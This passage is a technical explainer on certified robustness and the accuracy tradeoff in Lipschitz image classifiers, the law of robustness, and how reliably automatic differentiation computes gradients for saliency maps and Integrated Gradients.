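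If the classes overlap, the same input can belong to either class, so even ordinary accuracy cannot reach 100%. The Bayes error is the share of mistakes that no classifier can avoid. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) uses it to derive an upper limit on certified robust accuracy. In one experiment, training for certification lowered a small network's ordinary accuracy slightly, to 89.7%, and raised its certified robust accuracy to 84.2%, about 1.5 percentage points below the calculated limit.

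The best-known argument that robustness and accuracy conflict is *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019). They consider a task with one reliable feature and many weak ones. In a numerical version, the label y is 1 or −1, and the first feature equals y with probability 95% and −y otherwise. Each of 10,000 other features is 0.03·y plus noise with standard deviation 1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

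An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move all the weak features against the label, which changes their average from about 0.03·y to about −0.03·y. The classifier that uses this average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

No classifier in this example can be both very accurate on ordinary data and robust to the attack. After the attack, the weak features have exactly the distribution that they normally have for the other class. An attacked input from class 1 whose first feature is correct therefore looks like an ordinary input from class −1 whose first feature is wrong, and a classifier has to give both the same answer. Only 5% of ordinary inputs have a wrong first feature, but a very accurate classifier must get most of them right. It then misclassifies most of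 the attacked inputs that look the same, which make up 95% of all attacked inputs. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the ordinary error is δ, the robust accuracy in this example is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy.

The theorem is correct for this task, but it depends on an attacker being able to make one class look like the other. Prach and Lampert doubt that an attacker can do this in image recognition at the usual radii, since people recognise images accurately and aren't misled by tiny changes.

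Huster, Chiang and Chadha make the narrower objection in *Limitations of the Lipschitz Constant as a Defense Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) that ReLU networks with a limit on every layer's Lipschitz constant can't represent |x|. Networks with sorting activations or suitable residual layers avoid this problem, so the objection doesn't show that every Lipschitz classifier must lose accuracy.

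### Arguments that it need not fall

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in common image datasets. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest l-infinity distance between two images of different classes is about 0.21, while attacks are usually allowed to change each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. The balls of radius 0.031 around images of different classes therefore don't overlap, so a classifier could in principle be correct everywhere inside them.

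We can write down such a classifier. For two classes A and B, let d_A(x) and d_B(x) be the distances from x to the nearest example of each class, and define

s(x) = (d_B(x) − d_A(x))/2

The distance to a set is 1-Lipschitz, so s is too. If examples of different classes are at least 2r apart, then s is at least r at every example of A and at most −r at every example of B. Every example then has a certified radius of at least r. With a separation of 0.21, r is about 0.105, more than three times the usual limit.

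Yang and colleagues found that test images were also well separated from training images of other classes. They concluded that image classifiers can be both accurate and robust at these distances, and that the tradeoff seen in practice comes from training methods. However, they measured only a finite set of images, and other photographs from the same sources could lie closer to images of other classes.

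Béthune, Boissin and colleagues argue in *Pay attention to your loss* (2022) that a Lipschitz limit doesn't reduce the accuracy a classifier can reach. Replacing any two-class classifier's score with the signed distance to its decision boundary gives a 1-Lipschitz score with the same sign, so all predictions away from the boundary stay the same. The new classifier is therefore as accurate as the original, but its certified radii may be tiny because the boundary may run very close to the data.

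Training for large robustness radii lowers accuracy, but limiting the Lipschitz constant to 1 does not. Béthune and colleagues showed that the temperature of the loss determines the balance between accuracy and robustness during training.

Prach and Lampert confirmed this with a single 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10. With a loss that ignores the overall scale of the scores, it reached 93.2% ordinary accuracy and 0% certified robust accuracy. With a loss that rewards larger margins, it reached 76.8% ordinary accuracy and 61.7% certified robust accuracy. No setting in between achieved high accuracy on both measures. The architecture can evidently represent accurate classifiers, but it is unclear whether training can find one that is also robust.

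### Why training may not find a robust classifier

The score s from the separation argument classifies every test image correctly only if it is built from the test images and their labels. Built from the training images alone, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the closest training image. This classifier is perfectly robust on the training set, but it labels fewer than half of CIFAR-10's test images correctly.

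Prach and Lampert prove that in some tasks, no learning method can do well on new examples. In these tasks, every input has several large features, each equal to 1 or −1, and one tiny feature. A fixed rule φ assigns a label to each combination of the large features, and the tiny feature equals δ times that label, where δ is a small positive number.

Learning an accurate classifier is trivial because the sign of the tiny feature always gives the label. There is also a perfectly robust classifier that rounds each large feature to 1 or −1 and applies φ, so no change smaller than 1 can affect its output. But the learner doesn't know φ, and an attacker can set the tiny feature to zero with a change of size δ, leaving only the large features.

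Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and 16 large features. The features have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, so the training set covers at most about 1.5% of them. If every rule φ is equally likely, the labels of the other combinations are as unpredictable as coin tosses. Even a learner that memorizes all its examples is right under attack at most 1.5% + 98.5%/2 of the time, or about 50.8%. More examples would help, but each additional large feature doubles the number of combinations.

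Photographs that look alike usually have the same label, whereas the labels in the theorem need not follow any pattern. Prach and Lampert tested whether CIFAR-10 has anything in common with the example. They divided the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then kept only some components and trained one ordinary and one 1-Lipschitz network on the resulting images.

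| Components kept | Share of variation | Accuracy, ordinary network | Certified at 36/255, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1–16 and 513–3072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| all 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3072 contain only about 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network given only these components still reached 85% accuracy. Like the tiny feature, they reveal the class, but a small attack can overwhelm them. The first 16 components vary strongly but are less useful for predicting the class of a new image. When the images contained both groups but not the components in between, ordinary accuracy was 86% and certified robust accuracy was only 35%.

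However, the first 512 components alone were enough for 91% ordinary accuracy and 61% certified robust accuracy, close to the results on complete images. CIFAR-10 therefore contains small features that help ordinary networks, but a network needs almost none of them to be accurate. The experiment shows that a network can learn such features, and it is consistent with the finding that robust networks need more data. It doesn't prove that the small features cause the whole gap.

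### The law of robustness

Another possible obstacle is the size of the network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with p parameters that fits n noisy training examples with d input values each. They prove that, with high probability, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

√(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors. The theorem has three main assumptions:

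- The labels contain noise, so even the best possible prediction from the input has an average squared error σ² above zero. The model fits part of this noise, which brings its training error below σ² by some fixed amount ε.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry. In high dimensions, this means that an L-Lipschitz function of a random input almost always stays within a distance of about L/√d of its average. Points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 have this property.
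- The parameters have bounded size, and a small change in them changes the model's outputs only slightly.

The proof compares how many functions the model can choose from with how hard it is to fit noise. Each label is y = g(x) + z, where g(x) is the best prediction and z is noise with average zero. If a model f brings the training error at least ε below the noise variance σ², its outputs must correlate with the noise, so the average of f(x)·z over the training examples must be at least about ε/2.

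A single fixed L-Lipschitz function is very unlikely to reach a correlation of ε/2 with the noise. By isoperimetry, its outputs vary by only about L/√d, and because the noise is random, averaging over n examples reduces the typical correlation to about L/√(nd). The probability of reaching ε/2 is therefore at most roughly exp(−c·ndε²/L²) for some constant c.

If we round each of a model's p parameters to a fine grid, the model can represent about exp(p) different functions, ignoring a logarithmic factor in the exponent. The probability that any of them fits the noise is at most the number of functions times the probability that a single one does, or about exp(p − c·ndε²/L²). This is close to zero unless L² is at least on the order of ndε²/p. Taking the square root gives the law, with an additional factor of ε.

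CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images and d = 3,072 values per image, so nd is about 154 million. With p = 1.5 million parameters, √(nd/p) is about 10, and with 154 million it is about 1. About n parameters are usually enough to fit n labels, but under the law, a fit with a Lipschitz constant of about 1 needs d times as many.

However, the law doesn't explain why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low. Its formula assumes inputs that are typically a distance of about 1 from their average, but for CIFAR-10 that distance is about 14, since pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25. If a score fits labels of 1 and −1 exactly, certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/0.141, or 7.1, in pixel units. Rescaling the inputs to match the law's assumption raises this limit to about 100, and √(nd/p) equals 100 when p, the number of weights, is only about 15,000.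 This figure is very rough because the theorem leaves out constant factors, but LipNeXt has more than 10,000 times as many weights.

Real images also vary much more in some directions than in others, so isoperimetry with the full d = 3,072 is doubtful. Bubeck and Sellke suggest using a smaller effective dimension, which weakens the bound further. The law is only a lower bound, so a large network may still have a large Lipschitz constant. And it doesn't apply to a model that learns the general pattern without fitting the noise.

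Later work extended the result but also showed how much it depends on its assumptions. *A Direct Proof of a Unified Law of Robustness for Bregman Divergence Losses* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) proves a version for a wider family of losses and for models with several outputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops isoperimetry and proves a lower bound of order √(n/p) for arbitrary bounded inputs, without the factor d. When a network has more weights than training images, √(n/p) is below 1, so the bound rules out very little. The paper also proves a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for models of any size, but for CIFAR-10 n^(1/d) is only 1.004.

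Prach and Lampert's experiments also indicate that network size is not the main obstacle at present. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 passes over the training data, without random crops or flips and with a loss that demanded large margins. An eight-layer fully connected network reached almost perfect certified robust accuracy on the training images even at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255. Its certified robust accuracy on the test images was far lower at every radius.

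## When is the gradient of a network at an input well defined?

The gradient of a class score has one entry for each pixel value, so it is an obvious candidate for showing which pixels mattered. The simplest saliency map displays these entries as a picture. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, assume that the score is piecewise differentiable and define the map as the score's derivative with respect to the image. If the gradient at a three-pixel image is (3, −2, 0.1), brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03, while brightening the third by the same amount raises it by about 0.001.

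The picture also depends on how one displays the gradient values. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs, where a ball may be darker or lighter than its background, but that the sign is informative for white digits on black. They also capped the values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and without a cap the map could look almost entirely black.

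Gradient-based explanation assumes that the gradient exists at the input being explained. If the network's score is Lipschitz, Rademacher's theorem guarantees a gradient at almost every input. The score therefore has a gradient with probability 1 at an input drawn at random from a distribution with a density, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one at a particular photograph.

### Random inputs

If we draw an input from a distribution with a probability density, a Lipschitz score has a gradient at that input with probability 1. By Rademacher's theorem, the points where the score has no gradient form a set of measure zero. The probability of drawing one of them is the integral of the density over that set, which is zero. The same holds if we add Gaussian noise to every pixel value of a fixed image, since the noisy image has a density even if the score has no gradient at the original.

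Wherever the gradient exists, its l2 norm is at most the Lipschitz constant L. In a 1-Lipschitz network with 3,072 input values, the squares of the gradient's entries therefore sum to at most 1, so at most three entries can exceed 0.5 in absolute value.

### Averaging over noise

Raw saliency maps usually look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this is because the partial derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients at many copies of the image, each with random Gaussian noise added. They recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a similar method to reduce noise in maps of influential pixels in training images.

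For a Lipschitz score f, this average has an exact meaning. Let f̄(x) be the average of f(x + σZ), where Z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. If we move x by a small amount t along the i-th axis, whose unit vector is e, then

[f̄(x + te) − f̄(x)]/t = average of [f(x + σZ + te) − f(x + σZ)]/t

By Rademacher's theorem, f has a gradient at x + σZ with probability 1, so the fraction on the right approaches a partial derivative of f as t shrinks to 0. No fraction is ever larger than L in size, which allows us to take the limit inside the average. Doing this for every axis gives

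∇f̄(x) = average of ∇f(x + σZ)

With enough copies, SmoothGrad therefore computes the ordinary gradient of the averaged score. This gradient exists at every x, including points where f is not differentiable. For ReLU, the average gradient at x is the probability that x + σZ is positive. At x = 0 this is 1/2, and at x = −1 with σ = 1 it is about 0.16, although the gradient of ReLU there is 0.

The bound on the gradient's length also limits the sampling error. With n independent copies, the root-mean-square distance between the sample mean and the true average is at most L/√n, or about 0.14L for 50 copies. This guarantee is useful only if L is small compared with the average gradient.

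Without the Lipschitz condition, the gradient of the averaged function can differ from the average gradient. The Cantor function, for example, rises from 0 to 1 although its derivative is 0 almost everywhere. If we extend it by 0 on the left and 1 on the right, a noisy input has derivative 0 with probability 1, so the average gradient is 0 at every x. But the averaged function rises from near 0 far to the left to near 1 far to the right, and with σ = 1 its slope at x = 0.5 is about 0.375. The proof fails here because the difference quotients have no common bound, so we can't exchange the limit and the average.

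*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) disputes that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient, and describes the result as approximately the plain saliency map plus a series of higher-order derivatives multiplied by powers of the noise level σ. The two descriptions agree for f(x) = x³, where the average gradient is 3x² + 3σ², the original gradient plus a correction. They disagree for ReLU networks. For a single ReLU at x = −1 with Gaussian noise of σ = 1, the average gradient is about 0.16, but the series gives 0 because every derivative at that point is 0. The series uses only derivatives at the original input, so it misses neighbouring linear pieces.

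SmoothGrad measures something different from the plain gradient. On a photograph with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, noise with σ = 0.15 moves the image by an l2 distance of about 58. The averaged score therefore reflects the network's behaviour on visibly noisy images, and its gradient may not describe how the network responds to small changes in the original image.

### Stored images

Each colour value in a stored image has only 256 possible levels, so there are finitely many images of a given size. Their distribution therefore has no density, so the argument for random inputs doesn't apply. A Lipschitz function can lack a derivative at every input a computer can store, as in the earlier example of a function with a kink at every rational number.

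Even a small ReLU network can fail in this way at every stored image. Suppose the input is one pixel value x, and let

f(x) = average of |x − k/255| over k = 0, 1, …, 255

We can compute each absolute value with two ReLU units, so 512 units are enough. The function is 1-Lipschitz, but its slope jumps by 2/256 at every value that a stored pixel can take, so it has no derivative at any of those values.

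We can make a better argument for ordinary networks by treating the weights, rather than the input, as random. If every unit has its own bias, drawn from a distribution with a density, then a unit's input at a given image has zero probability of being exactly 0. Since there are finitely many units and possible images, with probability 1 no unit's input is 0 at any of these images, so the network has a gradient at all of them. But training adapts the weights to the data, computers round them, and many networks contain operations that this argument doesn't cover.

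One such operation is max-pooling, which keeps the largest number in each small group of neighbouring outputs and is not differentiable where two of them tie for the maximum. Park, Chun and Lee (2024), in *What Does Automatic Differentiation Compute for Neural Networks?*, counted such ties while training three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. In the first max-pooling layer, between 3.2% and 4.2% of the maxima were tied, often because two patches of the image were identical. A convolution applies the same weights to both, so their outputs are equal whatever the weights are.

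A tie between the inputs to a maximum can leave a network's score without a gradient with respect to the pixels. Suppose the score depends on the larger of the responses to two identical patches of blue sky in an ordinary photograph. Strengthening either response raises the maximum, but weakening only one leaves it unchanged, because max(x₁, x₂) is not differentiable at x₁ = x₂.

### How far the linear approximation reaches

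Differentiability at an input guarantees only that the gradient's linear prediction becomes accurate as the change in the input shrinks to zero, not that it is accurate at any particular distance. For example, a zigzag function whose slope alternates between 1 and −1 every 0.0005 is 1-Lipschitz and differentiable everywhere except at its corners. On a rising stretch, the linear prediction for a step of 0.1 is an increase of 0.1, but the function's output never varies by more than 0.0005.

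A Lipschitz constant L gives only a weak bound on the error of the gradient's linear prediction. For a step h, the actual and predicted changes are each at most L‖h‖ in size, so they differ by at most 2L‖h‖. The function |x|, which has L = 1, almost reaches this bound. At x = 0.001, the derivative predicts that moving left by 1 lowers the output by 1, but the output rises by 0.998.

For a ReLU network, we can compute a radius around an image within which the gradient stays constant. As long as no unit switches on or off, each unit's input is an affine function of the image, so the unit's distance from switching is the absolute value of its input divided by the length of that input's gradient. For example, an input of 0.02 with a gradient of length 4 gives a distance of 0.005. The radius is the smallest of these distances over all units, and the linear prediction is exact within it. The radius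 may be tiny, but the prediction may remain good beyond it if the neighboring linear pieces have similar gradients.

Smilkov and colleagues tested how quickly gradients change in Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They computed gradients along a straight line from a photograph to a copy with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. A person couldn't tell the two apart, and the network classified every image along the line correctly. Yet the derivatives with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values changed sharply, even after each gradient was divided by its largest entry. A gradient can therefore exist at an image and still describe the network's behavior poorly at almost identical images, though this single example doesn't measure how common the problem is.

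### Gradients that are zero almost everywhere

A function can have a derivative almost everywhere that gives no information about the function's behavior. If we encode the predicted label as 1 for "cat" and 0 for every other class, this number is constant on each side of a decision boundary, so its gradient is 0 everywhere except on the boundary, where the gradient is undefined. A saliency map of the label would therefore be blank for every image that isn't on a boundary, even if the network depends heavily on a few pixels.

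The same happens with an ensemble of decision trees, which is widely used for tables of data. Each tree compares input values with fixed thresholds and outputs a fixed number for each combination of results, so the average over many trees is also constant on boxes. The gradient is 0 inside every box, so it can't distinguish a feature that determines the output from one that no tree uses.

A function that outputs a classifier's predicted label jumps at decision boundaries, so it isn't Lipschitz and Rademacher's theorem doesn't apply. It is still differentiable almost everywhere, but its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so differentiability almost everywhere isn't enough to justify a gradient-based explanation. SmoothGrad averages these gradients over noisy copies of the input, so it also gives zero. Randomized smoothing instead averages the label over noise, which gives a probability for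 each class. This probability has a useful gradient because the formula for it uses the label's values, not the label's gradient.

### What software returns

In practice, software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each step of a program. It returns a value even at a kink, where the derivative doesn't exist. For example, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX use 0 as the derivative of ReLU at 0.

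This can give the wrong answer even when the true derivative exists. The function g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. If we write s for the value assigned to ReLU′(0), automatic differentiation at x = 0 computes

s · 1 − s · (−1) = 2s

The usual choice s = 0 gives 0. Choosing s = 1 gives 2, which is larger than the function's Lipschitz constant, so the bound on true gradients needn't hold for the values the software returns. Choosing s = 1/2 gives the correct derivative here, but not in general. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) also equals x, but s = 1/2 gives 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75 instead of 1.

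An image can trigger this error in many units at once. In a ReLU network without biases, an all-black image gives every first-layer unit an input of 0. With s = 0, the software returns a gradient of 0 for every pixel, whatever the weights are.

It is even possible to make the software wrong at every stored pixel value. For each k from 0 to 255, let

z_k(x) = (x − k/255) − ReLU(x − k/255) + ReLU(k/255 − x)

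In exact arithmetic, each z_k is 0 for every x, but automatic differentiation returns 1 for its derivative at x = k/255. Differentiating x minus the sum of all z_k this way therefore gives 0 at each of the 256 possible values, although the function equals x and its derivative is 1. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) gives a similar construction that covers every number a computer can represent.

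The derivative that software returns also depends on how the program is written. In *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, Boustany (2024) subtracted the outputs of two PyTorch programs that both compute the largest of t, 2t, 3t and 4t. The difference is always 0, but PyTorch returned a derivative of −1.5 at t = 0, where all four numbers tie. One program used only the derivative of t, which is 1, while the other averaged all four derivatives and got 2.5.

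### Why the chain rule needs more than Rademacher's theorem

Each layer of a network is Lipschitz, so by Rademacher's theorem it has a derivative at almost every input. This isn't enough to apply the chain rule to the whole network, because all of one layer's outputs may be points where the next layer has no derivative. Després (2024), in *A functional framework for nonsmooth autodiff with maxpooling functions*, uses the example max(x, x) = x. The first step maps x to the pair (x, x), and the maximum has no gradient at any such pair. The chain rule therefore doesn't apply, even though the complete function has derivative 1 everywhere.

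Murat and Trombetti published a theorem in 2003 that solves this problem for layers made of finitely many smooth pieces. We treat the crease as its own piece and choose a smooth function that agrees with the layer there. For the maximum, this function must equal y at every point (y, y), so the two entries of its gradient add up to 1 on the crease. We may choose (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1/2, 1/2) as the gradient, and with any of these the chain rule gives 1 for max(x, x). Després shows that with such choices in every layer, the chain rule gives the network's true gradient at almost every input.

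Bolte and Pauwels describe what automatic differentiation computes in a different way, in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning* (2019). A conservative gradient of f assigns a set D(x) of vectors to each input x. Suppose we move the input along any Lipschitz path γ(t). The definition requires that at almost every time t,

d/dt f(γ(t)) = v · γ′(t) for every v in D(γ(t))

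The ordinary gradient satisfies this equation wherever f is differentiable. The definition requires the equation to hold on creases too, even along a path that stays on a crease, although such a path has no volume. For max(x₁, x₂), the output rises at rate 1 along a diagonal path moving in direction (1, 1), so the entries of v must add up to 1 at almost every point of the diagonal. There, v can be (1, 0) or even (2, −1), but not (0, 0).

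The definition permits almost any value at an isolated point. A path for g either passes through x = 0 without spending any time there or rests there with speed 0, and in both cases the value assigned at 0 doesn't matter. D(0) may therefore contain other values alongside the correct 1, such as 100 or the incorrect 0 that software returns.

Bolte and Pauwels prove that automatic differentiation yields a conservative gradient if each step of the program uses one. A conservative gradient equals the ordinary gradient almost everywhere, so automatic differentiation computes the correct gradient of a ReLU network at almost every input. Clarke generalized gradients, which are averages of limits of nearby gradients, lack such an exact chain rule. For g at 0, combining the Clarke sets of the two units gives every number from 0 to 2, but the Clarke set of g contains only 1.

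### Derivatives in the weights

Two later results identify networks for which the software returns the correct gradient everywhere, or at least a Clarke generalized gradient. But both results concern the derivatives used in training, which are taken with respect to the weights and biases while the input is fixed. Saliency maps instead use derivatives with respect to the input.

Lee and colleagues prove that if every unit in a network has its own bias, automatic differentiation returns the true gradient in the parameters wherever it exists. If a unit's input is exactly 0 and the output depends on that unit, changing its bias turns the unit on or off and creates a kink in the output. So where the gradient exists, the output's derivative with respect to such a unit must be 0, and the value chosen for ReLU′(0) doesn't matter. Where the gradient doesn't exist, automatic differentiation returns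 a Clarke generalized gradient if it uses 0 or 1 for ReLU′(0).

The share of parameter settings at which a network has no gradient is at most the total number of kinks in its activations divided by the number of values each parameter can take. For a million ReLU units and 2³² possible values this is about 0.02%, but for 2¹⁶ values the bound exceeds 100% and so gives no information. The proof assumes that the software makes no rounding errors.

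The network g shows why this doesn't carry over to saliency maps. We give each unit a bias:

g(x) = ReLU(x + b₁) − ReLU(−x + b₂)

At x = b₁ = b₂ = 0, the software returns 0 for the derivatives with respect to both biases. This is a valid Clarke generalized gradient, because lowering both biases slightly turns both units off and makes the output constant, so the theorem holds. The software also returns 0 for the derivative with respect to x, but the correct value is 1. With the biases fixed at 0, moving x away from 0 always turns one unit on and the other off, so it never turns both off.

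Park and colleagues extend the results to convolutional networks, whose units share biases. The software always returns a Clarke generalized gradient in the parameters if the only kinks come from ReLU, every unit has a shared or separate bias, and there is no max-pooling. With max-pooling, the software can fail to return such a gradient, so they derived a condition that guarantees one and checked it during training. The condition held at all 7,820 training steps of their three convolutional networks, despite the many ties.

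When identical patches tie in this setting, it doesn't matter which output the software follows, because changing the weights changes both equally. It does matter for a saliency map, because the patches consist of different pixels. PyTorch's max-pooling follows the first of the tied outputs, so in the blue-sky example one patch gets all the credit and the other, though identical, gets none.

### Checking and correcting a gradient

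For a particular image, we can check the input to every unit. If none is 0 and no maximum has a tie, the network is affine near the image, and the software would return its true gradient if arithmetic were exact. If exactly one ReLU has input 0 and there are no ties, the software returns the gradient on one side of the crease, which is a Clarke generalized gradient. The error for g requires two units to have input 0 at once.

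A simple remedy is to move the image by a tiny random amount before computing the gradient. In exact arithmetic, the software then computes the correct gradient at the moved image with probability 1. If the original image lies inside a single affine piece, as x = 0 does for g, a small enough move leaves the true gradient unchanged. If it lies on a real crease, the result is the gradient of one of the adjacent pieces. Another random move may give the gradient of a different piece, which shows that the original image has no single gradient.

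*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method without randomness that Yurii Nesterov developed in the 1980s. The method fixes an ordered list of directions and resolves every kink using the first direction that breaks the tie. For g at 0, choosing the direction of increasing x turns the first unit on and the second off, so the derivative is 1. The opposite direction also gives 1. This "lexicographic" derivative has an exact chain rule, but the standard version needs as many directions as there are inputs. For an image with 3,072 values, it takes on the order of 3,072 times as much computation as evaluating the network, whereas ordinary backpropagation takes only a small multiple of the computation for one evaluation.

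### How often the choice matters numerically

The input to a ReLU should almost never be exactly 0 by chance, but rounding makes this more common. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) trained two otherwise identical networks on MNIST, one with ReLU′(0) = 0 and one with ReLU′(0) = 1. The networks' weights agreed exactly until step 65, when a unit in the first hidden layer received an input of exactly 0. The difference disappeared with 64-bit numbers.

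They also drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units and computed gradients over all of MNIST with each. The two choices of ReLU′(0) gave different gradients on at least some of the data for every set of weights in 16-bit arithmetic, 40% of the sets in 32-bit and none in 64-bit. In the 32-bit case, only a few batches caused the differences.

Boustany repeated this type of test for max-pooling, comparing a program that follows the first tied value with one that averages over all of them. On CIFAR-10 with VGG11, a standard convolutional network, every set of weights produced gradient differences above a threshold for ordinary computing noise in both 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happened on about 47% of the batches. In 64-bit arithmetic, no set of weights produced differences above the threshold.

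The effect on training seems small. Boustany found no effect on accuracy from realistic ways of handling ties. Bertoin and colleagues first reported that the value of ReLU′(0) strongly affected accuracy, but according to Boustany, their 2023 erratum reported a much weaker effect.

Both studies compared gradients with respect to the weights, summed over batches of images, and neither examined saliency maps. Their percentages therefore don't measure how often the gradient of a score at a single image is wrong. An error that is harmless in training may also matter more in an explanation, because training can recover from one bad step among thousands, while a saliency map may rely on a single gradient.

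Using 64-bit numbers makes accidental zeros much rarer, but it doesn't remove ties between identical patches or zeros caused by black pixels. Rounding can also give a unit's input the wrong sign without making it exactly 0, and the software then returns the gradient of a neighbouring piece. A careful check should therefore test whether each unit's input is larger in absolute value than its possible rounding error, not just whether it differs from 0.

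## What happens when an explanation adds up gradients along a path?

A feature can strongly affect an output even if its gradient at the input is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so an explanation based on that gradient assigns x no importance, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The paper's method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this by adding up gradients along a path from a reference input to the input being explained.

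### The baseline and the formula

We first choose a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image. We then follow the straight line from x′ to the actual input x. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

A feature's attribution is the change in the feature multiplied by the average partial derivative along the line. For f with baseline 0 and input 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2 and the attribution is 2 · 1/2 = 1.

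With two features, the method also has to divide the credit between them. Let F = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The first feature is the smaller one along the whole line, so it gets 1 and the second gets 0. The Shapley value, an older rule from economics, switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages over all orders. The output rises only at the last switch, whichever feature that is, so each feature gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

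In both examples the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in output from the baseline to the input. This property is called completeness. If the score at the baseline is close to zero, as it often is for a black image, the attributions add up to roughly the whole score at the input.

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at equally spaced points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the integral. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the change in output, and using more points if they don't. For f, 20 points give 0.9 and 300 give 0.993, if the software uses ReLU′(0) = 0.

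The choice of baseline matters because a feature that equals its baseline value always gets an attribution of 0. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that with a black baseline, the black pixels of a blackbird get no attribution even if the network uses them to recognise the bird.

### What completeness requires

The argument for completeness treats the output along the line as a function of one number, h(t) = F(x′ + t(x − x′)). It then uses the chain rule to write h′(t) as the sum of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂F/∂xᵢ over all features. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′) on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right.

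Sundararajan and colleagues claim completeness for every F that is "differentiable almost everywhere". In a footnote, they define this to mean that F is continuous and that the discontinuities of each partial derivative form a set of measure zero. They say that networks built from sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling meet this condition.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, object that this isn't enough. Their first counterexample is the Cantor function. With baseline 0 and input 1, the attribution is 0 although the output rises by 1. We could exclude the Cantor function by requiring the derivative to exist everywhere, but that would also exclude ReLU.

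The Cantor function is not Lipschitz, so this counterexample doesn't affect ReLU networks, although the second one does. The function max(x₁, x₂) is Lipschitz but has no gradient anywhere on the line x₁ = x₂. In two or more dimensions every straight path has measure zero, so Rademacher's theorem doesn't guarantee a gradient at even one point of a particular path.

Lerma and Lucas therefore make differentiability on the path a separate assumption. Let F be a Lipschitz score on an open set U, and let γ be a smooth path in U such that F is differentiable at γ(t) for almost every t between 0 and 1. Then

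∫ ∇F(γ(t)) · γ′(t) dt = F(γ(1)) − F(γ(0))

The proof has three steps:

- The speed of γ is bounded, so γ is Lipschitz, and therefore h(t) = F(γ(t)) is Lipschitz too.
- A Lipschitz function of one variable satisfies the fundamental theorem of calculus, so h(1) − h(0) is the integral of h′.
- Wherever F is differentiable at γ(t), the chain rule gives h′(t) = ∇F(γ(t)) · γ′(t). By assumption this covers almost every t.

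Only the last step uses the new assumption. The first two steps hold on every smooth path, so the output has a rate of change at almost every moment, and these rates add up to the total change. On a bad path we can't divide the rate among the features, because the partial derivatives don't exist.

### A path that stays on a crease

For max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the path is the diagonal, and the output rises steadily from 0 to 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, use the same example and conclude that the attribution does not exist. They restrict the method to cases where it is defined.

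Software returns an answer anyway. The following calculation does not come from any of these papers, but it is easy to check with the chain rule. We can write the maximum in two ways:

| Program | Derivatives on the diagonal, with ReLU′(0) = 0 | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0 and 1 | (0, 1) |
| x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 1 and 0 | (1, 0) |

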